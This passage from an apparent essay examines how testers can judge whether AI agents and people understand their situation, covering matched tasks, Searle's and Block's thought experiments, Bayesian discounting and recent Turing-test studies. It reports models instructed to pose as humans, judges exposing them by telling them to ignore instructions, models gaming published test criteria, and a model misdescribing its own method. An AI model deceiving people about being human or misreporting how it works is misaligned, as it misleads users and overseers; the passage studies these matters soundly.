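This is strong evidence against giving models personality and attitude questionnaires, but it applies less directly to questions about a subject's situation. A questionnaire has no answer key and relies on people describing themselves consistently, whereas the question of whether the siren is a drill has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who answers. But an answer key isn't enough. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions a very small computer program from 2003 that did fairly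 well on many IQ tests, which have correct answers, though nobody thought the program was intelligent. A high score on those tests is reasonable evidence of intelligence in a person because people have no such program to rely on.

Sühr and colleagues also ask for less than their title suggests. They accept that some human traits might apply to machines, but object to assuming so without substantial evidence. Millière and Rathkopf, who start from human abilities and revise that starting point as they learn more about models, could largely agree. The remaining dispute is mostly about who has to provide the evidence and what a tester may conclude in the meantime.

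We can't require measurement invariance to be established before every comparison, because that would also rule out many comparisons within one kind of subject. The patient in the windowless ward isn't comparable with a person at home until she has a calendar. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that we can't assume invariance between two language models. The MMLU benchmark has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's total score substantially without making it more intelligent in general.

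Establishing invariance for models is hard because it isn't clear what the population is. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of the same few. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat one model as an individual or as a population, since it can take on different characters and give different answers in different runs. But researchers can test copies of the same model with the options in a different order.

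Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. Such tests could avoid questions that make no sense for a machine, but they wouldn't ensure that a model's answers match its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* presents a questionnaire made for models, and the paper's title reports a gap between their answers and their behaviour. A test that only models can take also can't show whether a model understands its situation as well as a person would.

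### Matched tasks and profiles

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest keeping the task the same for everyone and changing only the interface, which is how a subject receives the task and responds to it. They mention Kate Allatt, who doctors thought was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell words by blinking. A fair interface must not add information about the task or hide any. A calendar in a patient's ward and a date in a machine's prompt would meet this condition when testing whether a subject can work out how long ago something happened, but not when testing whether it can keep count of the days.

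Researchers have given people and some simple learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces, and people didn't clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the exercises were a poor measure of intelligence. This is sensible, because everybody already believed that people were more intelligent than those programs. But a tester who doesn't know beforehand whether a person or a current model understands better can't use the same reasoning, because he can't tell a bad test from a surprising result.

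An identical task may not suit both subjects. The test with the stocktake, for example, is about whether an agent notices that the reason for an instruction has gone. A hospital patient can take a version of it:

| Part of the test | Patient | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Eat nothing until after your scan | Hold all orders until the stocktake is over |
| Relevant news | She hears a nurse say that the doctor has cancelled the scan | An email mentions that the stocktake finished on Friday |
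| Irrelevant news | She hears that the scanner is on the second floor | An email mentions who is doing the stocktake |
| Evidence of understanding | She asks for lunch after the relevant news only | It releases the orders, or asks about them, after the relevant news only |

The two versions still aren't equal. A hungry patient has a reason to listen for news of her scan, while one who feels sick may understand her situation but not ask for lunch. The patient who feels sick is like an animal that recognises itself in the mirror but doesn't care about the mark. The tester could add a task in which hunger discourages the correct response. He could tell the patient that she may eat because the scan isn't until tomorrow, let her overhear that it has been moved to this afternoon, and see whether she stops eating or asks a nurse.

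Meertens and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks for each ability. The tasks should show how consistently a subject succeeds, whether it still succeeds when conditions get worse, and whether it can cope with something new. They help most if they have different weaknesses. If all of them depend on reading English, a subject that reads it badly will fail them all, and the tester will learn nothing new from the extra failures. Comparative psychologists already adapt some tasks, such as pulling a string to get food, for different species, but researchers still disagree about whether the adapted tasks measure the same ability in each species.

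Meertens and colleagues set four requirements for evaluating awareness in artificial systems:

1. It should suit the setting in which the system works. A warehouse robot and a medical image classifier need different information.
2. It should measure several dimensions separately.
3. It should work at any scale, from a single robot to a swarm.
4. It should predict how well the system does particular tasks, but also identify abilities general enough to compare with those of other systems.

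The result is a profile instead of a single score, with five tentatively proposed dimensions: awareness of space, of time, of the system's own physical state, of its own thinking, and of the actions open to it. A windowless ward might lower a patient's result for time without affecting the others. An email agent might do well on time if it has a clock, while its physical state hardly matters to its work. Adding up the results would hide these differences and require the tester to decide how many points for time are worth one for space.

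A profile can also show that more awareness isn't always useful. In a 2026 study, Lee, Meertens and colleagues varied what a swarm of warehouse robots knew. The robots knew either the exact location of each box or only which quarter of the area it was in, and they could either only detect their own faults or diagnose them too. The robots with the most information of both kinds weren't the most efficient.

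Researchers have tried some of these remedies much more than others. Lampinen matched the conditions for people and models, and Lepori and Firestone gave people easier ways to show what they had heard. Both studies changed the earlier conclusion. Psychologists have long used several tasks for one ability in animals, which is how they corrected their view of dogs. Profiles are mostly a proposal. In the robot swarm study, researchers assumed that the robots were aware and measured how much awareness helped them. Meertens and colleagues draw hypothetical profiles for three very different machines and leave open how to compare a machine with a person. *AwarenessBench* gave tasks to both, but to far too few models and people to estimate α and λ reliably for each group.

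## What behaviour can establish about understanding

Suppose a tester makes his tests as fair as he can, and an AI agent passes all of them. It answers questions about its situation that it hasn't prepared for, changes its mind when events require it, and acts on the change. Some philosophers would call this good evidence that the agent understands its situation. Others think that no behaviour, however good, could settle whether it does. Several of the arguments below also concern experience, but they apply to understanding separately.

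### How we judge other people

Descartes thought that using words appropriately was the only reliable outward sign of thought. He could imagine a machine that uttered certain words in response to certain stimuli, but he didn't believe that a machine could reply sensibly in the endless variety of circumstances that people can deal with (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game that tests for much the same ability. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

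The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that a machine wouldn't equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of what it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that on this view one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that the same would hold for another person. People usually follow what Turing called a "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

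We accept that other people understand things because of how they behave, and a machine might one day behave just as well. If we still denied that it understood, we would be holding it to a standard we don't apply to one another.

A critic can reply that we don't rely on behaviour alone. When Carol explains the fire drill, her colleagues know that she has a brain like theirs and learned to talk as they did. They can reasonably suppose that she reached her answer much as they would have, but they can't suppose this about a machine. A defender of Turing can answer that people credited one another with understanding long before they knew what brains were for. This shows that we don't need to know about brains to do so, but Carol's colleagues still have more evidence about her than they would have about a machine that gave the same explanation.

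Turing also had a demanding kind of conversation in mind. He imagined an examiner asking a poet why she had written "a summer's day" in her sonnet when "a spring day" might do as well. She says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and she says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a candidate has only learned something by heart. Even so, Freire and colleagues point out that Turing never said that success in the game logically guaranteed thought.

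### A machine with every answer on file

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any such test without understanding anything. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the judge types a question, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

Block said that this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking behind its answers. If he is right, two agents could behave identically in a test even though only one understood anything. Understanding would then depend on how an agent produces its answers as well as how good they are.

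Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many replies. Suppose, conservatively, that the judge asks 30 questions and can choose each one from 1,000 sensible options. There are then 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible series of questions, and the machine needs a stored reply for every one. That is about ten billion times as many replies as there are atoms in the observable universe.

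Block replied that the size made no difference, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. That is fair for his purpose, but a tester wants to know what explains the answers he gets, and he can rule out an explanation that requires more storage than the universe could hold. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has defended the Turing test in roughly this way.

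Small tables of memorised answers are a more realistic worry. A model may have memorised the answers to a public benchmark, and a worker may have memorised the rule about lifts. The tester can respond by asking more questions, since the number of possible conversations grows much faster than anyone's store of answers. Questions about the present are especially useful. If the judge asks Block's machine what day it is, it can only print what somebody wrote down in advance. The programmers could add a clock and a camera and store a reply for every possible signal from them, but this would make an already impossibly large table even larger.

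### The man with the rule book

John Searle's 1980 argument covers any computer program, including one that stores no answers. Searle, who can't read Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters with the rules to work out which characters to pass back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean.

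Searle reasons that he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so if this doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

Most critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but deny that Searle's conclusion follows. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and his notes, and the system as a whole may understand. Carol, likewise, understands fire drills even though no single cell in her brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

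Defenders of the systems reply can say that one head would then contain two systems. The man would describe his own family if somebody asked about it in English, but the answers in Chinese might consistently describe a different family without his knowing. This is odd, but so is the whole case, and it is hard to see how the man's ignorance could prove that nothing else in the arrangement understands.

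In Searle's Chinese room, a man who can't read Chinese answers Chinese notes by following rules. Suppose someone passes in a note saying that the building is on fire. The rules may produce a grateful reply that recommends the back stairs, while the man stays at his desk. A tester would see a good answer but no action based on it. That failure would disappear if the rules also controlled a robot that carried the room's contents outside. Searle considered a version with a robot and thought it added no understanding, because the man would just have more symbols to handle.

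If Searle is right, no behaviour could show that running a program is enough to make a computer understand its situation. He thought understanding depends on causal powers that brains have, but he gave testers no way to check for those powers. The systems reply lets testers treat the room's behaviour as evidence of understanding, though it doesn't show that the room understands.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, think that Searle and Block underestimate fluent conversation. It requires unspoken knowledge that people ordinarily need years in a community to acquire, so it is a real competence and more than mimicry. But critics of machine understanding doubt that a machine needs what people ordinarily need to converse fluently.

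### Finding out that one was wrong

Donald Davidson argued in 1982 that some behaviour is more revealing because only an agent with a certain concept could produce it. He imagined believing that he had a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. He would be surprised, and he took surprise to require both a change of belief and an awareness of the contrast between what one believed and what turned out to be true. Someone aware of that contrast must grasp that a belief can be false, and so must have the concept of belief.

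When smoke comes out of the window, Carol might say, "I thought it was a drill!" She has corrected her view of the building and recognised that she had held a mistaken one. Someone who can do this has a reason to check her other beliefs about that morning, such as her belief that everybody was out.

One objection is that much simpler creatures seem to be surprised, like the babies who stared at the floating object. Even a program with no concept of belief can compare its prediction with the next sensor reading and flag the difference. Davidson could answer that such creatures are only startled, or have only registered a mismatch. That answer protects his argument but makes surprise harder to use as a test, because the tester must then distinguish surprise from these other reactions. Davidson also held that having any beliefs requires the concept of belief, and therefore language. Many philosophers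 find that implausible because it implies that babies and dogs have no beliefs.

A tester can use the part about error without the rest. After an agent changes its mind, the tester can ask what it thought before, what misled it, and what else it now doubts. An AI agent that says "I was wrong about the stocktake" may only be repeating a phrase that is common after corrections. If it then finds two other decisions that rested on the same mistake and reverses them, it probably has some understanding of what it got wrong.

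### Surfaces and what lies behind them

Even a subject that handles new cases well may be responding only to what it can observe. Brian Hare and his colleagues reported in 2000 that a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one for food tends to go for a piece that a barrier hides from its rival. The low-ranking chimpanzee seems to understand what its rival can see.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that the chimpanzee could pass using only a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant animal has been facing with no barrier in between. A chimpanzee that did think about seeing would still have to work out what its rival saw from the direction of the rival's face, the barrier and the food. It could make the same predictions about the rival's behaviour directly from those observations, without thinking about seeing. So more experiments of the same type can't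 separate the two explanations, however many the animal passes.

Another proposed test lets a chimpanzee try on two headpieces whose visors look the same from outside except for their colour. It can see through one visor but not the other. The chimpanzee then begs for food from two people, each wearing one of the headpieces. It has never watched anyone behave in these visors, so it has no rule about them. To choose the person who can see, it must use its own experience of the visors to work out what somebody else can see.

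Fumihiro Kano and his colleagues used a similar idea in 2019, with a barrier that apes had found to be either opaque or see-through at close range. The apes' eye movements suggested that they expected a person behind the barrier to act differently depending on which kind it was. A critic can explain this result with another rule, perhaps one that links the barrier to the apes' own earlier trouble seeing past it. But this rule has to connect the apes' own experience to another individual's behaviour in a new setting, and the more such cases it covers, the less it differs from a concept of seeing.

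The same design would work for an AI agent. Suppose the tester tells the agent in the morning that, at this company, a green dot beside an email means the sender has withdrawn it. In the afternoon, an email with a green dot arrives, saying that the stocktake is over. Taken alone, the email's text is a reason to release the orders the agent is holding. Nothing in the agent's training gave a green dot this meaning. So if the agent keeps holding the orders, but releases them when the same email comes without a dot, it has used what it learned that morning about its own circumstances.

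### Stripes without a sting

Hoverflies have black and yellow stripes like a wasp's but no sting. They have the stripes because birds that avoid wasps avoid them too. Someone who knows this can't infer from an insect's stripes alone that it can sting.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober use mimicry to argue against inferring consciousness from what a machine says. In people, certain kinds of talk indicate an inner state. Developers train chatbots to produce similar talk because of how people respond to it. Once we know this, the talk no longer gives us the usual reason to believe in the inner state. The argument doesn't show that the state is absent, and other evidence could still suggest that it is present.

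The mimicry argument was originally made against machine consciousness. It also applies to understanding, but less strongly. A hoverfly's stripes protect it even though it has no sting, whereas a model that has to predict the answers to sums will do better if it learns to add. Claude 3.5 Haiku did learn a method of adding, although the method it described was not the one it used. A model that learns to imitate people who understand something may therefore come to understand it too. The argument is stronger against consciousness because it is much less clear that having experiences would help a model to predict text.

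Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a related difficulty, the gaming problem. Researchers who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for signs such as tending a wound. Unlike a crab, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of how people in pain behave, and probably also on the researchers' lists of signs. It can therefore meet their criteria without feeling pain. Training that rewards convincing answers is enough to produce this result, even if the model doesn't intend to cheat.

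The same can happen with questions about fire drills once a tester has published them.

### The same answer from two subjects

Bayes's theorem shows how much this matters. It gives the odds that a subject understands, after a right answer, as

odds after = odds before × P(right answer | understands) / P(right answer | doesn't understand)

Suppose a tester asks a subject why everybody is standing in the car park. Before hearing the answer, the tester thinks the subject is as likely to understand the situation as not. The figures below are invented.

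| Subject and question | Right answer if it understands | Right answer if it doesn't | Chance it understands after a right answer | Chance it understands after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary question | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Model trained on such answers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Person who has rehearsed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Any of them, answer impossible to learn beforehand | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

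A right answer from the person multiplies the odds that the person understands by 0.9/0.1, or nine, which raises the probability from 50% to 90%. A right answer from the model, even if it is word for word the same, multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 60%. The results differ only because the model is more likely than the person to give the right answer without understanding.

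Asking more questions of the same kind adds limited evidence. If the answers were independent, six right ones would multiply the odds that the model understands by about 11 (1.5⁶), slightly more than one right answer does for the person. But a model that learned one answer about fire drills from its training text probably learned the others there too.

A wrong answer is more informative about this model than a right one. A wrong answer lowers the probability that the model understands from 50% to 20%, while a right answer raises it only to 60%. This assumes that a model which understands would seldom fail, but unequal test conditions can easily make that assumption false.

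The last row shows the benefit of a question whose answer nobody could have learned in advance. The tester might invent a company that morning, with its own rules about who may end a stocktake, and ask what should happen to the orders if the only person with that authority is on a train. The model's chance of answering correctly without understanding falls back to 0.1, and the difference between the two subjects disappears. A new question may also be harder for those who do understand, but even if their chance of answering correctly fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a right answer would still give an 86% probability of understanding. The tester therefore loses little by asking a hard question, as long as it is even harder to answer by guessing.

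The tester can't be certain that a question is new to a model, because he rarely knows everything in its training text. A model can also learn a general method for handling questions about authority and absence. But if that method works for any company the tester invents, the model can do much of what Evans's condition requires of a thinker who has the concepts.

A tester should discount an answer because of how the subject could have come by it, whether the subject is a person or a machine. The discount in the third row therefore also applies to a worker fresh from a fire-safety course and to a patient whose nurse has just told her the date. Many of the explanations people give for their conduct are also ones that anybody could have invented afterwards. Someone who accepts a rehearsed answer from a person but rejects the same answer from a model, because the model might have learned it,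 is applying a double standard.

He may also start with different odds. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that a model understands, an answer that multiplies the odds by nine raises that chance to 50%, and one that multiplies them by 1.5 raises it to 14%. Turing and his critics could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a machine understands, because they started with different odds. The starting odds for Carol should reflect what we know about her brain and upbringing.

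### People whom judges took for machines

Researchers have now played Turing's game many times. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figure of fooling judges 30% of the time after five minutes, which people often treat as the pass mark, was a prediction about the year 2000. The usual standard today is whether judges do better than guessing.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments first released in 2025. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The 284 participants were students in San Diego and paid volunteers online.

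Some of the models were told only that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

| System | Time limit | Judges chose it over the real person |
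|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

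Whenever a judge chose the machine as the human, he also mistook a real person for a machine. This happened in 479 of the 1,023 five-minute games (47%), and in almost three-quarters of the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute games as a replication with new participants, because five minutes might have been too short.

The judges had to call one of the two a machine, so some of these mistakes were forced on them. An earlier version of the test, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), avoided this by having each judge talk to only one partner and say whether it was human. Judges said it was for 67% of real people, 54% of the GPT-4 conversations and 22% of the ELIZA ones, so they took a third of the people for machines. In the speech experiment in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges also misclassified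 about 30% of dialogues between people.

Suppose a judge is equally likely to meet a person or GPT-4. By Bayes's theorem, the 2024 figures imply that when he says "human", the chance that he has met a person is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.54), or 55%, which is only slightly above the 50% chance before he gave his verdict.

Segersven and Henttonen carried out an independent test in Finland in May 2026, using ChatGPT 5.2. They expected judges to identify the model because it had probably seen much less everyday Finnish than English. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, their true accuracy when they decide could be as high as about two-thirds. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human. They were right in only two of these and wrong in 15, mostly because the model had written the colloquial answer.

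In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), all but one of the participants identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in conversations with no time limit. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, so the result may be due as much to the model as to the longer conversations.

### What the imitation game rewards

The game seems to measure how well a subject matches the judge's idea of a person. Jones and Bergen draw this conclusion because a real person can't be less human than GPT-4.5, even when a judge picks GPT-4.5 as the human. Judges mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

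Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at exposing a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about experience because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. In terms of the invented example, a machine has a high chance of answering such a question well without understanding. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

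In a Turing test, a subject's grasp of its situation can count against it. A model that truthfully says it is a language model taking part in an experiment loses at once, so to win, it has to describe its situation falsely. It might do this because it understands the test very well, or because it is following instructions about what to say.

GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test appears to have depended heavily on its instructions. With basic instructions saying that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, it won only 36% of games. It won more when the instructions also gave it a persona to adopt. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing wanted a machine to pick up human fallibility from its education, without special coaching. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able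 to work out how to do so.

The Finnish experiment partly answers him. The researchers described the test to the model and asked it to write the instructions, which recommended short replies, unfinished sentences and occasional forgetfulness. They added only a rule about reply length. So a newer model could work out what would seem human when asked. But it may have learned this from published accounts of earlier Turing tests, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have made such a plan unprompted.

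### What one success predicts

When a patient can explain why she is in hospital, her doctor can usually assume that she also knows her name and whether it is day or night. He has met many patients and knows roughly which abilities go together and which are lost first, so he can skip many questions.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we can't assume AI abilities follow the pattern we recognise in people. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. There are so many kinds that combining them into one score requires an arbitrary choice of weights. Because AI systems differ from people in construction and history, we should expect them to combine outstanding abilities with mistakes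 that hardly any person would make.

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but a model that does so doesn't necessarily have the other abilities that may go with a good score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to failures. Changes too small for people to see can make image-recognition systems mislabel images, and critics have concluded from this that the systems don't grasp what they are labelling. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues argued that the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

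Success on one test may predict more about other tests than is sometimes claimed. Psychologists generally find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and models that lead on one benchmark often lead on several. But a tester who knows that a model is generally strong still doesn't know where its gaps are. The reasoning models that followed most of the altered false-belief stories still went wrong when an object lay on top of a container, and nobody could have predicted that specific error from how people perform.

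A model's correct account of the stocktake is therefore good evidence that it understands the stocktake, provided it couldn't have learned the answer beforehand. The account is weaker evidence that the model knows what day it is, whose mailbox it is using, or whether the orders are real. A tester could reasonably skip some of these checks with Carol, but has to make them with the model.
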